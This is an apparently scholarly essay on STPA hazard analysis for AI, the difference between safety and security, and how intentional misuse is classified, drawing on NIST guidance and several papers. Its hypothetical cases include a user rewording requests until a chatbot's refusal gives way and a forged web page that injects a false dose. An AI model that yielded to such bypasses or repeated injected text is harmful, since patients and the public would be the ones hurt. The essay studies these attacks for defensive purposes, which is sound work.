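A row for the dose assistant would direct attention to the copied record, under interfaces, and the patient's age, under protected characteristics, which are both useful places to look. The table seems less suited to describing an environment, because several of Khlaaf's entries, including source code and the model's parameters, would be inside almost any boundary an analyst might choose. In the skin-cancer example, Khlaaf calls unrepresentative data a hazard, but Leveson and Thomas would call it a cause. In STPA, the hazard would be something like "the clinic tells a patient with cancer that the mark is harmless", and unrepresentative data would be one of several explanations.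 Khlaaf recommends also using STPA to find problems that arise when parts of a system interact. She leaves estimating likelihoods to future research, although her ratings depend on it.

The categories work best as prompts, and somebody still has to turn them into limits that staff or software can check. For the assistant, one limit might be "use only with the weight now in the hospital's record". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, makes such limits part of the safety claim. Its main claim about any system applies only "while operating within its defined scope". Developers must document that scope in advance, including the operating environment and foreseeable misuse, and must keep monitoring the system once it is in use. At 10 p.m. the dose assistant was outside the limit suggested above, and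 neither the software nor the doctor could detect this. A written limit would have protected the baby only if something had checked it before the suggestion appeared.

### What happened when researchers tried STPA on AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems when only a handful of examples existed. The first was a Dutch program meant to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second was a Canadian program that would adjust a diabetic patient's insulin automatically. The third was a type of image generator that artists use for storyboards. The lead author did most of the analysis and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Her access ranged from one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis program to monthly meetings over eight months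 for the insulin program.

The researchers drew three boundaries for each system, mostly around stages of its development and use, such as collecting data or building the model. They followed the handbook's rule and avoided a boundary around the model alone, because developers could choose the data and the design but had limited control over what the model learned from them. The insulin program was a partial exception. Its operation got a separate boundary because it would set doses by itself while running.

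The image generator needed a narrower boundary than "use of the demo", which could mean almost anything, so nobody could say whether a given hazard was controllable within it. The boundary was drawn around making and distributing one particular output, such as a storyboard for a video. This showed who controlled what: the artist writes the prompt, filters block some images, and a person decides whether to publish.

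One hazard in the sepsis study was a clinician misdiagnosing the patient. The researchers traced this partly to clinicians not understanding the alert, and they pointed out that an audit of the model alone could have found its performance acceptable. This argument is convincing but untested, since they did not carry out such an audit. They also noticed that the alert's place in the control diagram depended on hospital policy. The alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The same would be true of the dose assistant if the hospital required a written justification for every departure from its suggestions.

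Later work has mostly kept the method and adjusted it for trained models. *RL-STPA* (2026) addresses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It reinterprets STPA's steps, which map neatly onto parts designed by engineers, for controllers whose behaviour comes from training. Rismani and colleagues had already added a kind of loss scenario for models that change through retraining or wider use while their safeguards stay the same. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns an AI aid for people who run industrial plants, describes STPA as valuable because it covers the interaction of equipment, operators and procedures.

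Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, draws the boundary around an entire AI company. The system includes the company's staff, models and files, but not the public internet. He lists six losses, all to the company itself, such as stolen intellectual property and legal violations, though he notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security. One hazard is that an AI agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, and the matching constraint is that it must not. From this single worked example, Mylius concludes that STPA may reveal causes that less structured methods miss. His analysis uses 18 hazards, about twice as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend, and the ones he prints name a particular component, the agent, which Leveson and Thomas advise against. Stating the hazards for the company as a whole ("sensitive data leaves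 the company without authorisation") would shorten the list and also cover leaks by careless employees.

### Too narrow or too wide

A boundary that is too narrow can make hazards harder to prevent as well as hide their causes. Leveson notes that engineers might control a hazard of a spacecraft launch through the spacecraft, the launch site or the launch procedures. If they consider only the spacecraft, they may have to compromise its design to solve a problem that a change of procedure would have solved more easily. The developer of the dose model faces a similar problem if it works alone. It could train the model to state the weight it used, but a busy doctor might not notice that the number was wrong. A stronger safeguard might require training the model to question or refuse a large share of requests that depend on weight. That would slow down every doctor who uses the model, and doctors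 who see constant warnings may stop reading them.

Wide boundaries have no natural stopping point. The hospital lacks a night pharmacist because of its budget, which depends on the health ministry, which depends on voters. An analyst could follow the chain and write "the ministry must fund night pharmacists". This may be good advice, but if nobody from the ministry is involved in the analysis, no participant can meet that requirement. Each addition also brings more commands to examine, and each command can be unsafe in four ways.

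Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, faced this problem when analysing a generic AI developer. They set the boundary at the edge of the organisation and counted only losses to the developer's own stakeholders. They acknowledge that this appears to understate what is at stake, but think adding losses to society, such as deaths, would blur the boundary and make the analysis "too diffuse" to produce requirements anybody could act on.

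It is reasonable to be wary of drawing the system boundary around society, but leaving out society's losses is harder to justify. STPA keeps losses and boundaries separate so that analysts can count harm to people outside the system. The designers of a chemical plant can list the deaths of neighbours as a loss without putting the neighbours in the control diagram. An AI developer could do the same and still confine its hazards and constraints to things it controls. If a developer counts only its own losses, it may give too little priority to a hazard that mainly endangers the public, or miss it altogether.

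The list of losses can also grow. Rismani and colleagues include a loss of creativity for the image generator, and *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to assess the ethics of AI systems, includes a loss of fairness. Both concerns are reasonable, but each added loss makes the analysis longer, and people disagree far more about what counts as a loss of creativity than about what counts as a crash.

STPA is already labour-intensive and dependent on experts, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, which says it is used mainly in fields such as aviation, where people could die. The work can be worthwhile, however. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A hospital might reasonably put that much work into analysing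 an assistant that suggests doses for infants, but not one that drafts appointment letters.

Leveson and Thomas's rule doesn't fully settle where the boundary goes, because it treats "the system designers" as one group. The dose assistant has at least three: the model's developer, the product company and the hospital. Each could follow the rule correctly and draw a different boundary. The product company controls when its copy updates, and the hospital controls how staff correct weights. Each might reasonably treat the other's part as environment, and then neither would examine how a correction gets from one to the other. Analysts within one organisation can also disagree. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different boundaries from the same sources, and Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

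A set of nested diagrams works better than one enormous diagram. Leveson recommends starting with the larger system and passing constraints down to the designers of its parts. The hospital would start with the clinical service, in just enough detail to see where information has to travel, and derive the requirement that every suggestion use the patient's current weight. The product company would then work out how to meet that requirement, perhaps by having the model repeat the weight in its answer so that the software can compare it with the record. Each organisation would analyse only what it controls, and the path of a corrected weight would appear in the hospital's diagram even if it appeared in no other. However, the hospital may lack the bargaining power to impose its requirements. If it buys a finished product from a company with thousands of customers, it may be able to do little more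 than ask about the 3 a.m. update before signing the contract.

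## How does safety differ from security?

Before signing the contract, the hospital might also ask who else can change a patient's weight in the assistant's copy of the record. A nurse who types 42 instead of 4.2 and an intruder who makes the same change on purpose could cause the same overdose. Nearly any engineer would call the typing mistake a safety problem, but engineers would disagree about the intruder because they use two different definitions of safety and security.

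### Direction and intent

One definition distinguishes safety from security by the *direction of harm*. Safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. The other distinguishes them by *intent*, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering intentional harm.

People can use either definition for years without noticing the difference, because direction and intent give the same answer in the most familiar cases. An autopilot that mistakenly flies an aircraft into a hill causes outward, unintended harm, while the harm from a thief stealing a company's files is inward and deliberate. But analysts can't infer intent from the direction of a harm, and AI systems provide examples of all four combinations.

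| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **The system harms its environment** | The dose assistant uses an outdated weight, and a baby receives an overdose. *Safety by both definitions.* | A thief uses a language model to write emails that trick people into opening harmful attachments. **Disagreement:** *safety by direction, security by intent.* |
| **The environment harms the system** | Lightning strikes a data centre and ruins the only copy of a half-trained model. **Disagreement:** *security by direction, safety by intent.* | A rival breaks into a developer's servers and plants false examples in the training data. *Security by both definitions.* |

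Most arguments in AI concern intentional misuse, such as the thief's emails. The lightning strike attracts less interest, but it fits neither definition well, since few people would say that lightning had breached a model's security or that a ruined file threatened anybody's safety.

One incident can involve several of the harms in the table. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common chain in which an attacker compromises part of an AI system, the system then behaves abnormally, and people or property outside it suffer. The hospital case fits this pattern because the intruder corrupts the assistant's record and the assistant then harms the baby. If we distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm, a security failure has led to a safety failure, but if we distinguish them by intent, the whole incident is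 a matter of security. The chain can also stop early if a pharmacist notices the altered weight, in which case the intruder has corrupted the record without hurting a patient.

If the direction of harm separates safety from security, the classification depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary, and two teams could classify the same incident differently and both be correct. Suppose an outsider tricks the dose assistant into deleting the hospital's medication records. If the boundary encloses only the assistant, the records are outside it, so the system has harmed its environment, which is a safety problem. If the boundary encloses the whole clinical service, the records are inside it, so an outsider has harmed the system, which is a security problem.

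Intent doesn't change when the boundary moves, but it can be hard to establish. The manager and the thief who asked for the same email about Dana's deadline differed only in what they meant to do with it. Some people fit neither category. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed an AI system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016. Those users meant to provoke the chatbot, but many probably didn't mean to harm anybody.

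### Older trades and other languages

In 1992, Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson tried to separate safety from security by causal structure and by degree of harm. Roughly, they held that the failure of a safety-critical system hurts people directly, whereas the failure of a security-critical system helps someone else hurt them. They also distinguished absolute harms, such as death, from relative ones, such as losing ground to a competitor. The theft of an AI model is an example of a relative harm, because the developer can still use its own copy as before but has lost its lead.

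*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviews existing definitions of safety and security and builds a framework to expose their assumptions. The name abbreviates two contrasts, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental, which are the rows and columns of the table above. The paper uses the framework to compare definitions from power grids, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and finds inconsistencies and overlaps. Grid engineers, for example, often call a network secure if it can survive the sudden loss of a line, whether a storm or a saboteur brought the line down. Nuclear treaties instead distinguish safety from security by intent. As Qi and colleagues recount, negotiators treated nuclear safety as preventing accidents and nuclear security as preventing malicious acts, and the two fields developed separate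 laws and ways of sharing information.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet wanted to clarify the difference between safety and security because infrastructure projects bring together several kinds of engineer, and a misunderstanding early in a design can waste money or leave a risk that nobody covers. Translation adds to the difficulty. A French engineering glossary published by Techniques de l'Ingénieur uses *sûreté* for protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in *sûreté nucléaire*, which means nuclear safety, so the correct translation of *sûreté* depends on the industry.

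Chinese usually uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, proposes that computer scientists keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for protecting people and buildings. Without a second word, some technical phrases make no sense in translation. For example, "security-informed safety", an approach that takes attackers into account when arguing that a system is safe, becomes something like "safety-informed safety".

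Zhao's main example is a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker might bypass the check on software updates and install one that changes how the car perceives obstacles. If the review documents call this an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough and never ask for evidence that the car can reject a forged update.

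This is plausible, but Zhao doesn't give a case in which the shared word caused an accident, and he accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference and that context often makes the meaning clear within a single field. The strongest objection is that laws, standards and degree courses have already fixed the existing terms. Zhao would leave official titles alone and have authors add a note beside them. He also argues that this makes the change more urgent, because an ambiguous word spreads into forms, checklists and databases where nobody can explain it. A second word would help, but AI researchers still use "safety" and "security" inconsistently even though English has had both words for centuries.

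### What AI researchers mean

Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm a system might do to others, while security protects the system from "often-adversarial" agents or conditions in its environment. The word "often" allows for threats that aren't adversarial, such as lightning. She uses this distinction to criticise how AI developers have borrowed terms from cybersecurity. In traditional *red-teaming*, specialists stage an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model until it produces something harmful, and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf considers this safety work because it explores what the model might do to other people, and she suggests calling it "stress testing" instead.

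Qi and colleagues also use direction to define the goals of safety and security, but they differ from Khlaaf on how to classify probing with *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its training to refuse certain requests. Critics had dismissed jailbreaks, arguing that a model's instructions for building a bomb were too naive to be useful in practice. Qi and colleagues reply that the refusal is itself a property of the system worth protecting, so breaking it is a security failure even if the instructions are useless. Both classifications are reasonable, since Khlaaf considers where the output goes while Qi and colleagues consider what happened to the safeguard. Anyone who defines the terms by direction therefore has to specify what counts as harming a system, especially when the system still runs normally afterwards.

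Qi and colleagues also use intent to describe the *threat model*, meaning the assumptions about what might go wrong and who might cause it. Security work mostly assumes an adversary, while safety work has mostly assumed accidents, although they note that this is changing. Distinguishing the two threat models helps people judge safeguards more fairly. For example, training a model to follow human values may greatly reduce the harm it does to ordinary users even though a determined attacker can bypass that training, so someone who tests the training only against attackers might wrongly conclude that it achieves nothing.

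Bloomfield and Rushby say they use the classical definitions, which distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Later in the same paper, however, they describe safety as concerning any "unintended consequence" that harms the system's environment, and they include rogue users among the possible causes. A rogue user presumably intends the consequences. The passage makes sense if "unintended" means unintended by the system's designers, but that reading ignores the user's motive, and a definition by intent would classify the harm differently. Anyone who defines safety by intent therefore has to specify whose intent matters.

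*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, and illustrates the difference with two ways of protecting a message. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that noise has changed something. Eve can get around this check by altering the message and sending it with a new checksum. To catch Eve, Alice needs a code calculated with a secret key that only she and Bob have. The checksum is a safety measure and the keyed code is a security measure, because protection against chance can fail completely against an intelligent opponent.

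The example is a good argument for asking about intent, because the same message is damaged in both cases and direction would not distinguish them. But Lin and colleagues' formal definitions are narrower, since each specifies a direction as well as an intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, and AI security as resisting intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. Read literally, these definitions cover the overdose and the poisoned training data but leave out the thief's emails and the lightning. Their subsequent discussion partly fills this gap by treating deliberate exploitation of a model as a security matter.

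Definitions of safety and security can also overlap in legal writing. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines security by intent, as freedom from adversarial failures, and safety as freedom from accident or losses. A burglary also causes a loss, so safety defined this way could include much of security unless "losses" means only accidental ones.

### When a system does what its makers wanted

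AI developers also confuse safety with *value alignment*, which means designing an AI system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf argues that alignment is a kind of system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety engineers, by contrast, ask what harm could follow if the system does it. The autopilot that held its selected altitude as it approached a higher ridge met its requirement but was still dangerous.

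A hospital might similarly train a scheduling program to shorten waiting times. The program could do this by giving each patient six minutes with a doctor, and the doctors could then miss illnesses they would have found in fifteen. The program would have done what the hospital asked, and nobody would have intended the harm. Khlaaf thinks AI developers have been able to avoid looking for such harms by equating safety with meeting an intention.

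An alignment researcher would probably reply that the hospital never wanted missed diagnoses, so the program was not aligned with its values. That is fair, but the hospital could find out what its request had left out only by asking how shorter appointments might hurt people, which is a hazard analysis. Khlaaf similarly points out that even systems specified to prevent harm can have consequences that nobody explored. She goes further and says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, which seems too strict. A model that disregards its instructions can injure people, and training it to follow them can reduce that hazard, though it can't replace the search for others.

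### "AI safety" as an umbrella term

Many people in AI use "safety" to cover nearly every serious harm that AI might cause. Lin and colleagues trace this habit to the mid-2000s, when researchers worried mainly about future machines far more capable than people, and "safety" meant protecting humanity from them. An influential 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, concentrated on accidents and treated security as a separate but closely related field. As more people began to use AI, the word "safety" came to cover more of what could go wrong. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as Lin and colleagues quote it, included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", and the 2026 edition also covers malicious use.

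Adding malicious use to safety expands the term if intent is what separates safety from security, but not if the direction of harm is, because the model's output harms people outside the system. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which concerns AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, defines the broad use clearly. It calls safety the "umbrella" property of preventing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial", and reserves "security" for protecting the system and its assets from hostile interference. Under these definitions, a hidden instruction in a web page that takes control of the AI system is a security failure, and any harm the system then does to its user is a safety harm.

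*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines a different kind of widening. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 to describe how the meanings of words connected with harm gradually broaden. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act.

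Safety engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the natural environment. Fearnley and Habli compare this definition with how people now talk about AI safety. They find that "safety" has expanded to include systemic injustice, existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival) and less severe harms to mental wellbeing. Malicious use isn't one of their main examples. They attribute the change partly to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike an autopilot, can adapt to the individual emotional weaknesses of millions of people.

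Their categories are open to question. An event that killed everybody would plainly be an injury to health, so existential risk seems new mainly in its scale and in how little evidence there is about its likelihood. By 2014, engineers had also dropped "physical" from their own standard definition of harm. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the creep in meaning is good or bad overall. A wider definition can draw attention to suffering that people used to overlook, but it can also make the worst cases seem less serious by grouping them with mild ones.

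### Two institutes change their names

The British government announced the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 and its new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. According to Zhao, the government said that national security and criminal misuse would be central to the institute's work. Zhao cites the change as evidence that the two words have different uses in English. They do have different uses, but the new name fits only one of the definitions. Criminals who use a model to defraud people are harming the model's environment, so if the terms are defined by the direction of harm, much of the renamed institute's work is still about safety.

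In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which includes neither "safety" nor "security". Governments choose names partly for political reasons, so neither case is strong evidence about what the terms mean. Either name could also mislead an outsider about which hazards the staff examine.

### Should "AI safety" include malicious use?

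Using "safety" in the broad sense has advantages. A patient who receives an overdose is in the same danger whether a nurse mistyped the weight or an intruder changed it, and the same alarm on the infusion pump might prevent both overdoses. An institute or an international report with a broad remit can cover both cases without first deciding which field each belongs to. The broad term also gives the public one familiar word for what they want, which is for AI not to hurt people. Lin and colleagues, who argue for a strict separation, accept that it can be useful in public discussion and high-level policy.

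Confusion over whether "safety" includes security can affect both regulation and research funding. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation, assuming that it includes defence against attackers. Officials who usually treat safety and security separately then write rules that cover only accidents, and security is left out although nobody decided to exclude it. Research funders already separate the two. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excludes research on securing them against adversaries, while a programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funds defences against attacks on AI. A researcher working on such defences who assumed that "safe" included "secure" would therefore apply to the wrong programme.

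Using "safety" broadly also doesn't guarantee that an analysis will cover a broad range of harms. Bloomfield and Rushby would look beyond the worst cases in the Seoul Commitments to include the effects of AI that is merely "fairly good", such as lost jobs, worse work and a flood of mediocre information that leads people to mistrust institutions. None of these effects requires a malicious user. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a return to the traditional meaning of safety, but by Fearnley and Habli's standard they also use the word too broadly, because lost jobs and mistrust are not injuries to health, property or nature.

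The broad use is mostly harmless in a report's title, because readers can look inside to see what the report covers. It is much riskier in a regulation or a contract, because an engineer has to work out from the wording which harms to analyse and which people to defend against. The hospital could avoid the problem by leaving both words out of its contract and requiring the supplier to stop a wrong weight from reaching a dose calculation, whether a staff member entered it by mistake or an intruder put it there.

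## Does intentional misuse count as safety or security?

A contract can forbid wrong weights because nobody at the hospital wants them. Intentional misuse is harder to rule out, since the user wants the harm and may get exactly the answer he asked for. Misuse is a safety problem if we classify it by the direction of harm and a security problem if we classify it by intent. A developer can't tell what to do from either label, partly because people use "misuse" for several different things.

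### Four people and one chatbot

Imagine a public chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its developer has trained it to refuse to help with poisoning. Four people cause harm through it:

- **The forger** never opens the chatbot. He has a grudge against a drug company, so he publishes a web page that imitates the company's leaflet and gives ten times the correct dose. The chatbot reads the page and repeats the figure to a mother, who gives that dose to her son.
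- **The poisoner** asks how to kill his business partner without leaving a trace. The chatbot refuses, and he rewords the request until it answers.
- **The nephew** asks which common medicines make older people drowsy, as careful relatives do every day. The chatbot answers correctly. He uses the answer to sedate his aunt while he empties her bank account.
- **The father** enters his daughter's weight as 22, meaning pounds, but the chatbot assumes kilograms. She weighs about 10 kilograms, so for a drug given at 10 milligrams per kilogram it suggests 220 milligrams instead of 100.

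| Who acts | Who suffers | By direction of harm | By intent | Defences that can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forger, an outsider who corrupts the system | The mother's son | Security when the page corrupts the answer, safety when the boy takes the dose | Security | Use only verified leaflets, and block doses above a limit for the patient's age |
| The poisoner, a user who defeats a safeguard | His partner | Safety, though the failed refusal may also count as a security failure | Security | Harder-to-evade refusals, separate filters, and closing accounts that keep trying |
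| The nephew, a user who breaks nothing | His aunt | Safety | Security, though nobody attacked the system | Mostly outside the chatbot: a bank that questions the withdrawals, a doctor who notices the drowsiness |
| The father, a careless user | His daughter | Safety | Safety | Ask for the unit and the child's age, and block doses above a limit for that age |

Sorting by intent groups the forger, the poisoner and the nephew, yet no single defence would stop all three. Better refusals might stop the poisoner, but they would stop the nephew only if the chatbot refused everyone who asks about drowsiness, including relatives trying to prevent a fall. Sorting by direction groups the nephew with the father, although asking "pounds or kilograms?" would help only the father. The dose limit could catch both the father's slip and the forger's false leaflet, even though one is an accident and the other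 an attack.

Lin and colleagues sort misuse by whether the use is hostile. In their safety example, a user relies on wrong medical advice that a model gives because of gaps in its training data. It is strange to call this misuse, because the user did nothing unusual and the model was wrong. In their security example, an attacker manipulates a model into writing malicious code, which resembles the poisoner's case. The nephew falls between the two because he is hostile but didn't exploit any weakness in the chatbot.

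A person initiates all four cases, so none involves an AI agent that breaks into a computer without being asked to.

### When a security failure comes first

The forger's case follows the causal chain that Qi and colleagues describe, in which a compromised system leads to harm outside it. His web page corrupts the chatbot's answer, and the boy then takes a tenfold dose. A security team and a safety team could both correctly treat the incident as their responsibility.

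Different people can interrupt the chain of events. The developer can stop the chatbot from reading unverified pages. If that fails, a separate program can block the dose before it reaches the screen, or the mother may compare the answer with the leaflet in the box. A company that gave the whole incident to its security team might improve the first defence and neglect the other two.

Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition for safety, because an adversary can attack the safety measures. To prevent malicious use, the developer must therefore both teach the model to refuse harmful requests and protect those refusals from people who try to bypass them.

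Whether intentional misuse counts as safety or security affects how developers should test a model. Qi and colleagues note that early attempts to provoke language models into harmful answers seldom included the attacks that security researchers commonly considered. They ask testers to state whom they are testing against. Many blunt requests for poison might show how a chatbot responds to someone acting on impulse, but they would reveal little about how it responds to a determined poisoner.

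Conversely, Lin and colleagues point out that a safety flaw may give attackers an opening. A chatbot that treats all the text it receives as true is unsafe even if everyone is honest, because it will repeat a misprint. An attacker can exploit the same flaw by supplying false text. They add that a repair can create new weaknesses, so a developer that fixes one way around a safeguard may have to retest the rest of the safeguard.

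The nephew's case involves no security failure. An investigator who searched the chatbot's records for signs of an attack would find an ordinary question and a correct answer. Companies that check for misuse only by looking for broken safeguards will miss people like him.

### Does a harmless bypass matter?

Qi and colleagues count a jailbreak as a security failure even if it produces useless bomb instructions, though critics dismissed such cases. They accept that the danger from these answers was moderate when they wrote in 2024, but they think the contest between attackers and defenders of a *guardrail* (a safeguard against harmful requests) is worth studying in its own right. They argue that models will become more powerful and their answers more dangerous, and that developers will control those models better if they already understand how guardrails fail.

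The critics were asking a different question that also matters, which is how much extra harm a bypass makes possible. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for developers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes this question under *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. If the poisoner could have learned just as much from a library book, the bypass added little danger, even though the guardrail failed.

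Developers need to know both whether a guardrail can be bypassed and how much damage a bypass could do. A developer who looked only at damage might leave a weak guardrail alone until a more capable model made the weakness dangerous, while one who looked only at bypasses might spend months protecting information anyone can find in a library. Qi and colleagues have the better argument about research, because learning to build a guardrail takes time and a more capable model may arrive first. The critics have a good point about how alarmed the public should be by any particular bypass.

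Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has suggested that misuse becomes a security matter where there are guardrails. If a company hosts a model and it answers a request it should not answer, the company has had a security incident. By this rule, the poisoner caused a security incident but the nephew did not.

The rule is easy to apply when a company hosts the model, but it makes the classification depend on what the company chose to forbid. A company that forbade nothing would have no security incidents of this kind, even if its users poisoned many people. The rule is hard to apply to a model that people download and run on their own computers, because no host can refuse their requests.

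Someone who bypasses a guardrail doesn't necessarily mean harm. A bored teenager, a professional tester and the poisoner might all use the same trick. NIST therefore recommends that developers promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts, provided that the researchers act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting weaknesses. It also recommends paying people who find and report weaknesses. Developers can use these reports to learn how a guardrail fails, preferably before someone exploits it to cause harm.

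### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

In product safety, what the father did is called *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines this as using a product or system in a way that the supplier did not intend, but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a person who stands on a chair to change a light bulb is misusing the chair in this sense. Chair makers know people do this, so they should consider it when they decide how strong a chair has to be.

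The father's mistake fits the definition well. The chatbot's developer intended users to enter kilograms, but in a country where people weigh themselves in pounds, some will enter pounds. The developer therefore has to expect the mistake and design for it, and cannot dismiss the overdose by pointing to the instructions. The 2014 edition of the guide says that predictable behaviour includes that of all types of users, such as children, older people and people with disabilities.

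AI developers have plenty of careless behaviour to predict. Qi and colleagues mention lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and hold providers responsible for explaining what a model is for and where it is unreliable, because many ordinary users won't know. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people may use a system in "off-label or imaginative ways". The teenager who provokes a chatbot for fun is probably foreseeable too, since any company that opens a chatbot to the public should expect some people to try this.

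The concept only partly covers the nephew. The definition doesn't mention motive, and a developer with millions of users can safely predict that some are dishonest. But this prediction doesn't help the developer recognise them. Once the developer foresees the father's mistake, the remedy is fairly obvious, but it could foresee the nephew's crime in detail and still have no way to tell his question from an honest one.

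The poisoner is a little different. His attempt is predictable, but the wording that eventually succeeds may not be. He can also change it whenever the developer improves the guardrail, whereas people who keep standing on a chair don't make it harder to strengthen. The forger fits the concept least well. His tampering may be foreseeable, but he never uses the chatbot, so calling it "use" stretches the word.

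A developer that can foresee deliberate harm has a reason to consider it, but foreseeing it does little to show which defence would work. Whether a user's misuse excuses the developer in court is a separate legal question.

### What NIST asks of developers

NIST's draft defines misuse risk as the risk that somebody will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. It excludes accidents, so the father is outside its scope. It covers *dual-use foundation models*, which are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Examples of misuse include getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and creating sexual images of children. The draft acknowledges that people can also misuse smaller, specialised models.

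The current text is the second public draft, from January 2025. NIST expanded it after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The guidance is voluntary.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, NIST says that misuse risk does not depend on the model alone. It also depends on what malicious people want, what resources they have, how companies build the model into products and how well society can defend itself. The draft still focuses on the organisation that first develops the model. That organisation knows most about how the model works, can act early and decides how to release it. It often shares responsibility with others, such as cloud companies, websites that host models and businesses that build products on them.

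The draft sets seven objectives for developers: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor what users do, and disclose how they manage misuse risk. The work begins before training, when the developer writes *threat profiles*. Each one describes who might misuse the model, every task that person would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow.

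A criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's computers for ransom has to find a weakness in the network, write software that exploits it, get inside undetected, lock the files and collect the money. A model might help with the first two tasks but not the last. The developer then estimates how likely the attack is and how much damage it would do, compared with what the gang could do with the tools it already has. NIST points out that harm often requires a chain of tasks, so a high score on a test of one task doesn't show that the gang would succeed.

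Before release, the developer asks testers to defeat its safeguards. NIST says the testers should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If a gang might have six months and the testers have only two weeks, the developer can make up some of the difference by giving the testers greater access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts. It should also leave a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after the tests end. If the remaining risk is still too high, the developer should consider delaying or limiting the release.

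NIST distinguishes *unauthorized access* from *unauthorized use*. A thief who breaks into the developer's servers and copies the model gains unauthorized access. Someone with a legitimate account who jailbreaks the model or violates its terms of service makes unauthorized use of it. The poisoner belongs in the second group, and so does the nephew if the chatbot's terms forbid using it to hurt people, even though he didn't bypass any guardrails. This distinction seems more useful than calling both kinds of misuse security incidents or both safety incidents, because passwords and locked server rooms can keep a thief out but can't stop a customer from misusing the model.

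The draft recommends different measures for the two groups. It says a developer that relies on keeping a model secret should build the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. To counter misuse by customers, it suggests removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, scanning requests and answers, restricting who may use the riskiest features and releasing the model in stages. Staged release matters because a developer can close an account but has very little control over a model that people have already downloaded.

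Some of the recommended defences are outside the model. For example, developers can work with scientists to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders, which makes a biological attack harder whichever model the attacker used. Such defences are the most promising against people like the nephew, whose requests look innocent.

NIST calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and says that following its practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. Another weakness is that the draft lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Two developers with equally capable models could both follow the guidance carefully, and one might release its model while the other held it back.

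### Where misuse goes when something has happened

Organisations also have to classify misuse after it happens, so that the right people respond. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposes two categories. In the first, an AI system is "under attack", as when somebody steals a model or corrupts its training data. In the second, the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The second category includes both criminals' use of a model to attack others and *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact.

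This essentially divides cases by the direction of harm. The forger goes in the first category, and the nephew and the father go in the second. The poisoner is harder to place because the second category excludes harm that results from compromising an AI system's security properties. His place depends on whether a refusal is a security property, which is also the question that divides people over jailbreaks. Model theft is similarly hard to classify. Raunak and Cihon list it as an attack on AI and list training an uncensored model on another model's answers as misuse, though the original model's developer might reasonably regard both as theft.

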